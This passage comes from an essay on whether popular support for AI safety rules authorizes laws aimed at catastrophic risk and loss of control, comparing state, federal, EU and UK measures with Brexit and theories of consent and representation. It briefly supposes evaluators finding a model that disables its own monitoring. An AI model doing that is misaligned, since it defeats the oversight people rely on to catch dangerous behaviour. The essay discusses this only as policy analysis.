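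Large majorities in Verasight's survey supported a power to block releases and a requirement for independent review, but SB 53 includes neither. Instead of requiring review, it has companies disclose how far they used outside evaluators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of such laws, reports that California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and then removed it.

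Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. By contrast, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the center-right American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right first step because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That may be a good reason to pass a mild law, but a legislator who cites polls about mandatory independent testing to support SB 53 is citing support for a stronger law.

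### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amendments bring the act into line with California's law and put the state's financial regulator in charge of writing and enforcing detailed rules. The regulator could therefore still change what the act requires in practice. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* points out that the act deals with catastrophe, whereas most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

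The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models has a chapter on safety and security. Signing it is voluntary, but following it is one way for companies to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties apply to models trained with as little as a tenth of the computing power at which SB 53 applies, and the European AI Office can add smaller models that pose a systemic risk. The chapter covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

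| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | From 10²⁵ operations, or chosen by the AI Office |
| Developers with the most duties | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million | Any developer of a covered model |
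| Harm in view | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Similar to California | Also manipulation and violations of rights |
| Outside evaluators | Optional | Optional | Required, with exceptions |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Popular concerns left out | Jobs, bias, most harm to children, ordinary fraud, compensation | The same, and protection for whistleblowers | Jobs, compensation |

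The parent gets more from the EU code than from either state law. Under the code, a single death can be a serious incident that the developer must report within ten days. California and New York also require reports of some smaller incidents, but California's SB 53 counts a single death only in special cases, such as when a model has escaped human control. The unionist gets almost nothing from any of the three. None of them limits automation or the pace of development, or gives injured people a new right to damages.

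Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Of the state laws, it comes closest to what majorities tell pollsters they want, because it requires outside evaluation, as CSIS notes.

Of the popular measures, legislators have dropped liability most often. After the fight over SB 1047, state bills on frontier AI moved away from liability and towards transparency, according to a Carnegie Endowment review (2025). A guaranteed "off switch" was one of the most popular ideas in the AI Policy Institute's survey, but none of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York kept SB 1047's provision for fully shutting down a model.

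### What Congress is considering

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety, but its members had proposed several. The FRONTIER Act, the bill Trahan is revising, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size. It would set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

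Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the government could also block certain models from release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that who would run the safety tests was still in dispute. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks, said they concerned biological and nuclear threats. That scope is narrower than most definitions of catastrophic risk and leaves out loss of control. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

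The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, an outside check on companies' work, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could still pass stricter laws. The sponsors haven't finished the text, so most of the details are still to come.

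These federal proposals are closer than SB 53 to the binding rules people say they support, but they still mainly address catastrophic risk and leave chatbots for children, hiring tools and automation to other laws.

### Brexit

British voters endorsed leaving the European Union before anyone had specified what leaving would involve. In the referendum on June 23, 2016, 52 percent voted to leave. The ballot offered only "remain" and "leave", and the campaigners for leaving had never agreed on a single plan. When the Conservative peer Lord Ashcroft polled voters that day, about half of leave voters said their main reason was that Britain should make its own decisions. A third said it was control of immigration and borders.

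These voters could want quite different agreements with the EU. A customs union sets common tariffs but doesn't require free movement of people, so someone concerned only about immigration could accept one, but not someone who wanted Britain to make its own trade deals. Staying in the single market would have protected more of Britain's trade but required free movement to continue.

By March 2019 the House of Commons had twice rejected Prime Minister Theresa May's withdrawal agreement. Members then held nonbinding "indicative votes", in which they could support as many options as they liked. On March 27 they rejected all eight options, including leaving without an agreement, which lost by 400 votes to 160. On April 1 they rejected four more motions. A customs union came closest, losing by 276 to 273. No version of leaving won a majority, and neither did the options that would have allowed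 a second referendum or canceled the departure.

Some version might have been able to win, since Cabinet ministers abstained and some members voted against their second choice because they still hoped for their first. It took a general election that December, which Boris Johnson won with a specific withdrawal agreement for voters to judge, to settle what the referendum had left open. Britain left the following month.

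Brexit was difficult partly because the Leave majority was small. If *s* percent of people support a general measure and none of its opponents would accept a specific version, that version has majority support only if more than 50/*s* of the measure's supporters accept it. For Brexit, that was about 96 percent of Leave voters (50/52). For independent AI safety standards, which had 86 percent support in Quinnipiac's poll, it is about 58 percent. For company testing before release, which had 71 percent support, it is about 70 percent. Legislators writing a testing rule can therefore disappoint many supporters of testing and still keep a majority, which was almost impossible for Brexit negotiators.

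Different AI rules are also compatible in a way that versions of Brexit weren't. A state can test frontier models for help with bioweapons and also regulate children's chatbots, while Britain couldn't be both inside and outside a customs union. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counted more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted that year. Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks after he signed SB 53. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide, and it lets injured users sue. A single law can also address several concerns, as meat inspection did.

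This has limits. Legislative time is scarce, and Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. A federal law can also override state laws, as the Senate negotiators' draft would, though they had published no text by mid-September. If Congress regulated only catastrophic risks and also stopped states from regulating chatbots or hiring software, the choice would be much more like Brexit, because the parent might have to give up a law that protects her son to get one that doesn't.

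### A test for each measure

A legislator whose main concern is catastrophe can check her version of a popular measure by asking whether it still serves people's other reasons for supporting the measure, and whether people with those reasons would prefer her version to no rule at all.

If the answer to both is yes, she can fairly describe her rule as a version of what they endorsed. If they would merely prefer it to no rule, they have little reason to object to it, but she shouldn't present it as the rule they asked for. If they would rather have no rule, she can't claim their support for it.

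| Version aimed at catastrophe | Does it serve other grounds? | Would people with those grounds prefer it to no rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for weapons help and loss of control | A little, and more if evaluators also check for everyday harms | Almost certainly, if other protections remain |
| Liability only for catastrophic harm | Hardly at all | Probably, if ordinary claims remain possible |
| A pause until more powerful models are safe | Jobs, for a time | Probably, but most would rather have standards |

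The case for a mandate is strongest for testing. An SB 53-style law does little for the parent, but it does her no harm, and most supporters of safety standards also have some concern about human survival. Groups with other concerns have backed such laws too. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Service Employees International Union among SB 53's supporters. In September 2026, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies joined Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups concerned with extreme risks in a letter asking the Senate for binding standards and independent evaluation. The signatories described rules on children's chatbots as a further measure that deserves Congress's attention, and they asked Congress to leave states free to go beyond the federal standards. These organizations aren't voters, but they have studied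 the issue and have little reason to support a law that would harm the people they represent.

Legislators could easily improve a testing law by requiring companies to report serious injuries to individual users as well as disasters, and by having the outside evaluators check how a model treats teenagers. These changes would give the parent some of what she wanted without weakening the tests for bioweapons, though the unionist would still need a different law.

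A liability law limited to catastrophes would match public opinion less closely. The strongest poll results on liability concern harm to children, so a law that applied only above 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would exclude the cases respondents had in mind. They might still prefer it to no law, but a legislator couldn't cite the 80 percent who want companies liable for harming children as support for it. If the law also shielded companies from smaller claims, many of those people would have good reason to oppose it. A law that made ordinary claims easier and required insurance against very large ones would address both harm to children and catastrophic risk.

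The AI Policy Institute's question provides direct evidence about support for a safety pause because it stated when the ban would end. A majority of likely voters preferred the ban to no regulation, which suggests that many people who want AI rules for other reasons would accept it if the alternative were no rule. But a majority also preferred mandatory standards to the ban. Congress could pass those standards instead, so being preferred to no regulation is a low bar for the ban.

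## Whether support given for one purpose covers another

A testing law could give its supporters everything they wanted and still have a main purpose that many of them never considered. Suppose Congress passes a law under which evaluators check how AI models treat teenagers, as the parent in the earlier example hoped. The legislator who wrote it cares mostly about preventing loss of control over AI, and she added those checks to win votes. The parent has the rule she wanted, but she might object if told she had endorsed a policy against loss of control. Under the argument's sixth premise, her support counts toward that policy only if officials were open enough about their purpose.

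### The consent analogy

In personal life, someone who agrees to something under one description hasn't always agreed to it under another. In *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, Dougherty (2013) imagines someone who agrees to let an acquaintance dye her hair chestnut brown, when the acquaintance knows that the dye is pink. Her permission for brown dye doesn't extend to pink.

A case from medical research is closer to politics. Between 1990 and 1994, about 400 members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers studying diabetes. The consent form was broad enough to cover other "behavioral/medical" research, and scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and migration. The tribe sued in 2004, and members said they would never have agreed to the schizophrenia research, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among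 Native Americans*. They received money and their samples back in a 2010 settlement. A poll question about "AI safety" could likewise be worded broadly enough to cover purposes that respondents weren't thinking of.

If every missing detail canceled consent, nobody could consent to anything. Dougherty therefore asks whether a hidden fact is a *deal-breaker*, meaning that the person is unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead if the fact is true. Merely disliking the fact isn't enough. An easy check is whether the person would have refused if they had known. Dougherty, in *Deception and Consent*, calls this a flawed rule of thumb, because consent depends on what people actually intend, not on what they would have done in other circumstances. The test is still useful for public opinion, since pollsters can tell people a fact and count how many refuse.

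In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021) hold instead that a deceived person's consent is valid but is consent to something other than what happened. On their account, the conventions of language help settle what an agreement covers. If the same applies to polls, people who support "safety testing" have endorsed whatever those words normally include. Testing whether an AI would help someone make bioweapons would probably qualify, but a limit on the speed of AI development would not.

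Public support also differs from personal consent because a law binds people who opposed it. One person's refusal is enough to stop something that requires their consent, but a measure with 86 percent support could lose two in five of its supporters because they disagreed with its purpose and still have a majority.

Support can fall sharply when a specific purpose is named. De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016), in *The moral concerns of biobank donors*, surveyed about 1,600 American adults on giving tissue to a biobank, which stores samples for future research. At first, 68 percent were willing to donate for any study the biobank allowed. When the survey then described seven possible uses, willingness fell to 56.5 percent for research on vaccines against biological weapons, which might require the government to develop such weapons itself, and to 49.5 percent for research on safer abortion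 methods. Of the people who had agreed at first, 70 percent refused at least one use, so only a fifth of the whole sample agreed both at first and to all seven uses.

Respondents had just read that some research might conflict with donors' beliefs, which may have encouraged them to refuse. Still, the survey is a reason not to treat general agreement as agreement to every purpose. The largest drop, for abortion research, was 18.5 points. A drop of that size would leave independent AI safety standards with about two-thirds support.

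### Whether supporters would have refused

The AI Policy Institute's June survey comes close to applying the test to AI, because the mandatory standards it described listed bioweapons and AI that evades human control as dangers to prevent. Respondents preferred these standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, with support from 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans. If many people who want AI rules would reject them for aiming to prevent catastrophe, these standards should have done badly.

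The result shows that the purpose didn't deter most voters, but they may not have chosen the standards because of it. Someone who cared about neither danger could have picked the standards to avoid having no rules.

The breakdown by party suggests that a policy's stated purpose may matter to some voters. Among Democrats, 72 percent supported requiring companies to run safety tests before release, but only 56 percent supported federal testing for national security risks. The drop among Republicans was smaller, from 72 to 65 percent. The two questions also differed in who would run the tests, so the purpose may not have caused these drops. But some Democrats who want testing may distrust what a Republican administration does in the name of national security.

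The survey also didn't ask whether people would bear a large, definite cost to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a testing law costs the average household $5 a year and prevents $8 worth of fraud and other everyday harm. People who think runaway AI is science fiction still benefit, even if the law's author had another purpose. Now suppose a strict limit on AI development costs each household $500 a year and prevents the same $8 of everyday harm. The other $492 pays only for protection against catastrophe, which people who supported the limit to reduce everyday harm hadn't asked for.

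If a law costs *C* and its benefits apart from preventing catastrophe are worth *B*, preventing catastrophe has to justify the remaining cost, *C* − *B*. If the remaining cost is zero or less, people who support the law for other reasons have little to complain about. If it is large, officials need evidence that people would pay it to prevent catastrophe, and the 78 percent doesn't show this. The survey's closest question was about a temporary ban on more powerful systems, which would probably be expensive, and most voters preferred standards to a ban.

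### Stating the purpose in public

Dougherty distinguishes two explanations for why deception undermines consent. One starts from the duties of the person seeking consent, such as a doctor's duty to disclose a treatment's risks. The other starts from what the person giving consent has to know, so an innocent misunderstanding could undermine consent as much as a lie.

The second approach is too demanding. It requires voters to know why a bill's sponsors wrote it, and most don't, so almost no law would have public authorization. An approach based on duties is more workable, but it requires an account of what officials must disclose.

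The oldest answer is *publicity*, the requirement that officials be able to state a policy's justification openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. For example, a ruler who plans to break treaties whenever it suits him can't announce the plan without losing other states' trust.

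Kant's test is hypothetical, so officials can pass it without having announced anything. A legislator passes if she could explain to voters her fear of losing control of AI without defeating her own policy. The test allows some secrets, such as the date of an inspection, if the government could defend surprise inspections in public. Kant pointed out that someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide bad intentions, so passing doesn't prove that a policy is just.

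A mandate also seems to require that a rule's purpose actually be made public, because people can't take into account a purpose nobody has told them about. Recent AI rules do fairly well by this standard. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in its text, and Trahan wrote in a newspaper-style essay that Congress should begin with catastrophic risk. Most voters will never read either one, but they, or journalists and campaigners on their behalf, can find out what the rules are for.

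### Sincerity and candor

Officials can state a purpose openly without believing in it. In *Judicial Sincerity*, the legal scholar Micah Schwartzman (2008) argues that judges must believe the reasons they give because courts use the state's power to coerce people. Those people should be able to understand and challenge the grounds for a decision, which they can't do if the judge hides them. The same is true of legislators. If a bill's sponsor fears runaway AI but talks only about scams, experts who doubt the danger can't question her evidence for it.

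Schwartzman distinguishes sincerity from candor. Sincere people say only what they believe. Candor also requires some disclosure, but people disagree about how much. A narrow definition requires speakers to say enough to avoid knowingly misleading anyone, while a broad one requires them to disclose everything they consider relevant.

He illustrates the difference with a judge who thinks either of two legal reasons would be enough to decide a case. The judge prefers the first, but his colleagues reject it, so he writes an opinion that gives only the second. The judge is sincere, because he believes what he wrote, and he hasn't misled anyone about the basis of the court's decision, but he isn't candid in the broad sense.

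A legislator might think that protecting children and preventing loss of control of AI would each be enough to justify a testing law. She can then sincerely tell a parents' meeting that the law is justified because it protects children. She would be insincere if she thought that reason was too weak on its own.

The legislator could also mislead people without saying anything false. Schwartzman cites a story about Saint Athanasius, whose persecutors met him rowing on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he answered, and rowed on. If the parent asks whether a law will protect her son and the legislator replies that it makes companies test their models, the answer may be just as misleading, because the tests might cover only bioweapons.

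Critics of judicial sincerity say that judges sometimes need to hide their reasons to keep a majority together or to persuade the public to comply. A legislator could argue that if she talked about human extinction, she would lose votes and children would then lose the protection too. That might justify her silence if the law is important enough. But she couldn't then cite the support she gained as authority for a purpose she hid to gain it.

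Philosophers of public reason disagree about how much sincerity politics requires. Jonathan Quong thinks people should offer others only arguments they reasonably believe those others would be justified in accepting. Tyndal (2019), in *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement*, considers this too strong, because someone who proposes a policy isn't yet demanding that anyone obey it. He agrees that manipulation is wrong, such as using an argument one knows is invalid to persuade a listener who can't see the mistake. But his argument covers private citizens, and he allows that officials may have different duties. Legislators go on to vote for laws that people have to obey, so they can rely less on the difference between proposing and demanding.

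Schwartzman also defends sincerity in political argument generally, but he doesn't require people's stated reasons to be the ones that motivate them. The philosopher Robert Audi, by contrast, thought citizens should support a coercive law only if they had an adequate secular reason that both justified the law and was enough to motivate them. His critics reply that a speaker's motives don't affect whether an argument is good.

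That seems right as a view of what justifies a law, but motives can still affect whether people would have supported it. *Motive Matters* discusses someone who opposes affirmative action only because he dislikes black people, although others oppose it for respectable reasons. In AI policy, a company might promote a sound testing law mainly because the cost would hurt smaller competitors. Many supporters of regulation distrust AI companies, so they could be more likely to withdraw their support over that motive than over a legislator's fear of catastrophe.

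### Whether a legislature has a purpose

A defender of the premise could reply that a law has no single purpose for officials to disclose. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'" (1992) that hundreds of members vote for a bill for their own reasons, which may not add up to a collective intention. Which bill they choose may also depend more on procedure than on what they want.

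Suppose a legislature has three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Testing | Slowdown | No rule |
| B | Slowdown | No rule | Testing |
| C | No rule | Testing | Slowdown |

Two of the three groups prefer testing to a slowdown, two prefer a slowdown to no rule, and two prefer no rule to testing. If members first choose between no rule and a slowdown, the slowdown wins and then loses to testing. If they first choose between testing and a slowdown, testing wins and then loses to no rule. Whoever sets the order of votes can decide the result, so the result does not show what the legislature as a whole intended.

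Many legal scholars share some of this doubt. *Inside Congress's Mind* (Manning, 2015) notes that otherwise opposed schools of thought agree that Congress has no subjective intention on the hard questions that reach the courts. But *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* calls the general objection "cheap intent skepticism" and points out that groups like Congress do act and make decisions. On this view, we can use the legislative context to learn what a decision means without imagining that Congress has a mind.

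Shepsle's argument shows that the parent can't accuse Congress of having one secret purpose. It protects the legislator who wrote the law less, since she has her own purposes and can be honest or dishonest about them. Congress can also state a purpose in the text of a law, whatever its members privately think. Bell (2000), in *The Public Justification Approach to Statutory Interpretation*, treats the record of a law's passage as evidence of how lawmakers justified it to the public, which matters even if they had no shared intention. The sixth premise requires only such a public record and sponsors who believe what they say in it.

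### When an agency claims too much

Courts face a similar question when an agency uses an old law for a new purpose. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a plan to cut carbon emissions by moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The agency relied on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act that required it to base limits on the "best system of emission reduction". In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the section didn't give the agency this power. The Court applied the *major questions doctrine*, under which an agency that claims sweeping authority over a matter of great economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly gave it that authority.

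Postell's *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* describes two versions of the doctrine. In one, courts read laws narrowly to avoid the constitutional problem of Congress giving away its power to legislate. In the other, which Justice Amy Coney Barrett has championed, courts use common sense to work out what Congress meant. In a 2023 case, Barrett described a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. If the babysitter takes them on an overnight trip to an amusement park, she has arguably obeyed the words, but few parents would think they had authorized it.

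Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented in the EPA case, argued that Congress often uses broad language on purpose, so that agencies can deal with problems it didn't foresee. The public might do the same. Someone who tells a pollster that government should keep AI under human control may be happy to leave the methods to people who know more.

The doctrine doesn't apply to Congress, which gets its power to pass AI laws from the Constitution, not from polls. But Barrett's and Kagan's arguments are useful for deciding what poll respondents meant. Kagan's reading is reasonable for the details of a testing program, but Barrett's is better for measures that would surprise most supporters, such as halting the development of more powerful models based on polls about safety standards.

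### A defense law and AI reports

The US government has used an old law for AI safety. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could direct industry to meet national defense needs. In October 2023, President Biden used it to require developers of powerful models to report to the Commerce Department on how they trained and protected the models and how the models performed in safety tests. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which contains this requirement, begins by citing dangers as varied as fraud, bias, lost jobs, weak competition and threats to national security.

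Critics argued that a law about defense production couldn't support these duties. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a member from South Carolina said that the new powers had no logical end because AI was not a temporary emergency. The member added that the attorneys general of 20 states considered the reporting rules unlawful. Neil Chilson, a technology policy researcher, told lawmakers that the order would let the government watch a whole industry for risks unrelated to production, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Mercatus Center contrasted the order's broad social concerns with the Cold War law behind its reporting rules.

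The Biden administration replied that AI threatened national security, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). Congress had also expanded the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" several times, and officials had used the act to get masks and ventilators made during the COVID-19 pandemic. A memo from the Institute for Law & AI called the critics' main arguments "legally dubious". The act lets presidents collect information they consider necessary to carry it out, and does not limit this power to wartime.

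The memo still called the order unusual. The Commerce Department had mostly used this power for one-time surveys of an industry, while the order required reports indefinitely. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had objected even to peacetime surveys as an intrusion on American businesses. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on the dispute.

A year later, his administration considered using the same law against an AI company's own restrictions. Grantham-Philips reports in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to open its technology to unrestricted military use or risk losing its government contract. Officials warned that they might invoke the Defense Production Act to use the company's products without its approval.

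According to an analysis in Lawfare, this threat probably relied on the law's power to compel companies, which is much stronger than the power Biden had used to collect information. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the law doesn't cover AI, but it didn't make every demand lawful. People who had welcomed the order because they wanted safer AI had not agreed to help the military override a developer's limits, so their support for the reports can't be evidence that they accepted this later use.

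### When support carries over

Support for a measure can count toward a purpose that supporters didn't have, under these conditions:

- Officials stated the purpose publicly before they claimed the support.
- Enough supporters would still accept the measure, knowing its purpose, to make up a majority.
- Officials believed the reasons they gave, and the law serves those reasons too.
- Supporters' own reasons justify the cost, or supporters have knowingly accepted the extra cost of the officials' purpose.
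- Officials don't later use the law's powers for a very different purpose without seeking support for that as well.

A testing law could meet all five conditions. Its sponsors can say they want to prevent catastrophes, a majority of likely voters chose standards that named this aim, and evaluators can also check for everyday harms at little extra cost. A strict limit on AI development would struggle to meet the cost condition, even if its sponsors were open about their aim.

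If sponsors disclose their purpose only after a law has passed, the public can still approve of that purpose. Until it does, the sponsors may have permission, but they can't claim authorization for a purpose that voters had no chance to consider.

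## Acting without a mandate, and obtaining one

A legislator who can't show that the public endorsed her AI law may still be entitled to pass it. Congress regularly passes laws that no pollster has asked about, and few people think them improper. Whether policy against catastrophe needs a mandate depends on what representatives are supposed to do and on who bears the consequences if they misjudge the danger.

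### Delegates and trustees

A representative can act as a *delegate*, who does what constituents want, or as a *trustee*, who does what she thinks is best for them. Edmund Burke gave the best-known defense of the trustee role in 1774, in a speech to the Bristol voters who had just elected him to Parliament. The city's other new member had promised to follow voters' instructions, and Burke answered that a representative owes constituents his judgment and betrays them if he gives it up to follow their opinion. He argued that Parliament decides by debate, so binding instructions would let people three hundred miles away settle a question before hearing the arguments.

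His point applies to AI testing. A member of Congress can question evaluators for an afternoon and read a classified briefing on bioweapons, while many poll respondents have thought about the subject for only a few seconds.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that whether people think representatives should use their own judgment or follow their constituents depends partly on how they see political questions. Representatives should use their judgment if the questions have right answers that informed people can find, but they have little reason to overrule their constituents if the questions are matters of preference. AI policy raises both kinds of question. How easily a model could escape its developer's control is a factual matter, though experts disagree about it. How much risk a country should accept in return for faster medical research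 depends on what people value, and expertise in machine learning doesn't qualify anyone to make that choice for them.

Pitkin thought that representatives must act in their constituents' interest and respond to them. Representatives may go against their constituents' wishes, but not persistently, and they must be able to explain why doing so serves those people. By this standard, a legislator needs no prior mandate for a testing law, which most people say they want anyway. A legislator who supported a ban on more powerful models would owe voters a much fuller explanation, because most of them prefer safety standards to a ban.

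### Legitimacy from input and from results

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described two sources of a government's legitimacy. A decision has *input legitimacy* if it reflects what the people want, and *output legitimacy* if it solves their problems. Nobody votes on interest rates, for example, but many people accept a central bank's authority as long as it keeps inflation low. Scharpf looked for institutions, such as elections and independent expert bodies, that give officials reasons to serve the public, because he didn't think good intentions were enough.

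A mandate is a kind of input legitimacy. If results can also justify a policy, officials might not need a mandate to prevent a catastrophe. But it is hard to tell whether prevention worked. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that might have failed when the year changed to 2000. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. If ten years pass under an AI testing law without a catastrophe, its supporters and opponents will have the same argument.

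Smaller results would be easier to judge. If evaluators find that a model disables its own monitoring, and the company fixes the problem before release, the public can see what the tests achieved. Trahan's requirement that companies report near misses would therefore help voters judge the law, if the government published the reports.

### Protection that nobody asked for

Governments protect people from many dangers without being asked. In 1833, Britain created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, used this example in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to argue that governments need the expertise to enforce their laws. The inspectorate is also a good example of protection without a mandate, because the children working in the mills had no vote and neither did most of their parents.

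People born after an AI disaster, or never born because of one, can't vote or answer a poll today. A majority of current voters can accept a risk to themselves, but it is much less clear that they can accept it for everyone who comes later. On the view that they can't, officials are trustees for future people, and their duty to protect them doesn't depend on whether current voters want the protection.

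The main objection is that this reasoning lets experts impose costs on everyone else because of their own estimate of a disputed risk. Suppose a rule costs *C* per year, a disaster would cost *D*, and the rule lowers the yearly probability of the disaster by Δ*p*. The rule is worth its cost if

Δ*p* × *D* > *C*.

Suppose the rule costs $5 billion and the disaster would cost $10 trillion. Two experts agree that the rule would halve the risk of the disaster, but one puts that risk at 1 percent a year and the other at 0.01 percent. The first expert therefore values the protection at $50 billion a year, ten times the cost of the rule, while the second values it at $0.5 billion, a tenth of the cost. The government's decision depends on which expert it listens to, and nobody can yet say with confidence which is right.

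Counting future people makes the problem worse. If their losses make the disaster a thousand times as bad, the rule is worth $500 billion a year even by the second expert's estimate. But the same reasoning would justify far harsher rules, including some that most living people would hate. Officials should be cautious about relying solely on an argument that can justify almost any cost without anyone's agreement. Future people also gain from medical research and economic growth, so the strictest policy isn't automatically the best one for them.

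Defenders reply that voters can remove officials who get it wrong. Burke found this out himself. He supported freer trade with Ireland and fewer restrictions on Catholics, both of which were unpopular in Bristol, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election there because he expected to lose. (He stayed in Parliament by taking a seat in Malton, where a political ally controlled the vote.)

The threat of being voted out is a weaker check on members over AI policy than it was on Burke over trade with Ireland. Voters who rank AI near the bottom of their concerns are unlikely to replace a member over it, so the threat will come mostly from small groups that care intensely. Voters also can't remove the experts. To address this, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, would have researchers inform decisions about which risks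 society should accept, but the government would make those decisions and answer to Parliament.

The reply works best when a policy does little damage before voters can reverse it. Congress could repeal a testing law after two years, and companies would have lost some time and money. A long halt to AI development might bankrupt companies and delay treatments for people who would die in the meantime, and no later election could undo that. So officials can reasonably rely on their duty to protect people when they pass a testing law, but they should seek clearer public support before ordering a halt. If Amodei is right that a dangerous loss of control could become possible within a year, there might not be time for an election first. In that case an order with an expiry date would be easier to defend than a permanent one.

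### Labour's promise to regulate frontier AI

If there is time, a party can ask for a mandate by promising a policy before an election, as the UK's Labour Party did in 2024. Its manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The same sentence of the manifesto also promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons.

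In Britain, such a promise limits, by convention, how far the House of Lords will oppose a bill. The unelected Lords can delay most bills by about a year. Labour won a landslide in 1945 but had very few members in the Lords. The leader of the Conservative peers, the future Lord Salisbury, argued that voters had seen Labour's program and that the Lords should not frustrate it. Under the resulting *Salisbury convention*, the Lords may suggest improvements to a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise, but they don't vote it down or pass amendments that would wreck it.

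The convention assumes that people who elect a party have endorsed its policies, which Dahl denied. After Labour won the 2005 election with 35 percent of the vote, Liberal Democrat peers objected that so small a share could not bind them. Labour's share in 2024 was 34 percent. Still, its promise on AI was more specific than most claims of a mandate. Labour specified which companies the law would cover and that the rules would be binding, but not which dangers they would address.

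The convention treats a manifesto promise as an authorization rather than an instruction. It removes an obstacle for the government but doesn't require the government to introduce a bill.

The Labour government never introduced its promised AI bill. In July 2024 King Charles read out its first legislative program, which said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) reports that the program did not propose a specific law. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, later said that the government would legislate to make frontier AI companies release their safety data. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* also quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, so he was open that preventing this was part of the bill's purpose. IAPP notes that a later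 King's Speech contained no AI bill.

By the fall of 2026, Labour had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and faced more pressure to legislate after AI agents attacked government systems in several countries. Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his argument that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law. Developers who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by the copyright owners, but the law does not ban them from training frontier models.

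Days later Narayan told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks. The government then proposed a clause for a cybersecurity bill giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected to how little attention the government had drawn to the clause. If the clause passes, it could deliver part of the manifesto's promise, though in a bill that most people would take to be about protecting hospitals and power stations from hackers.

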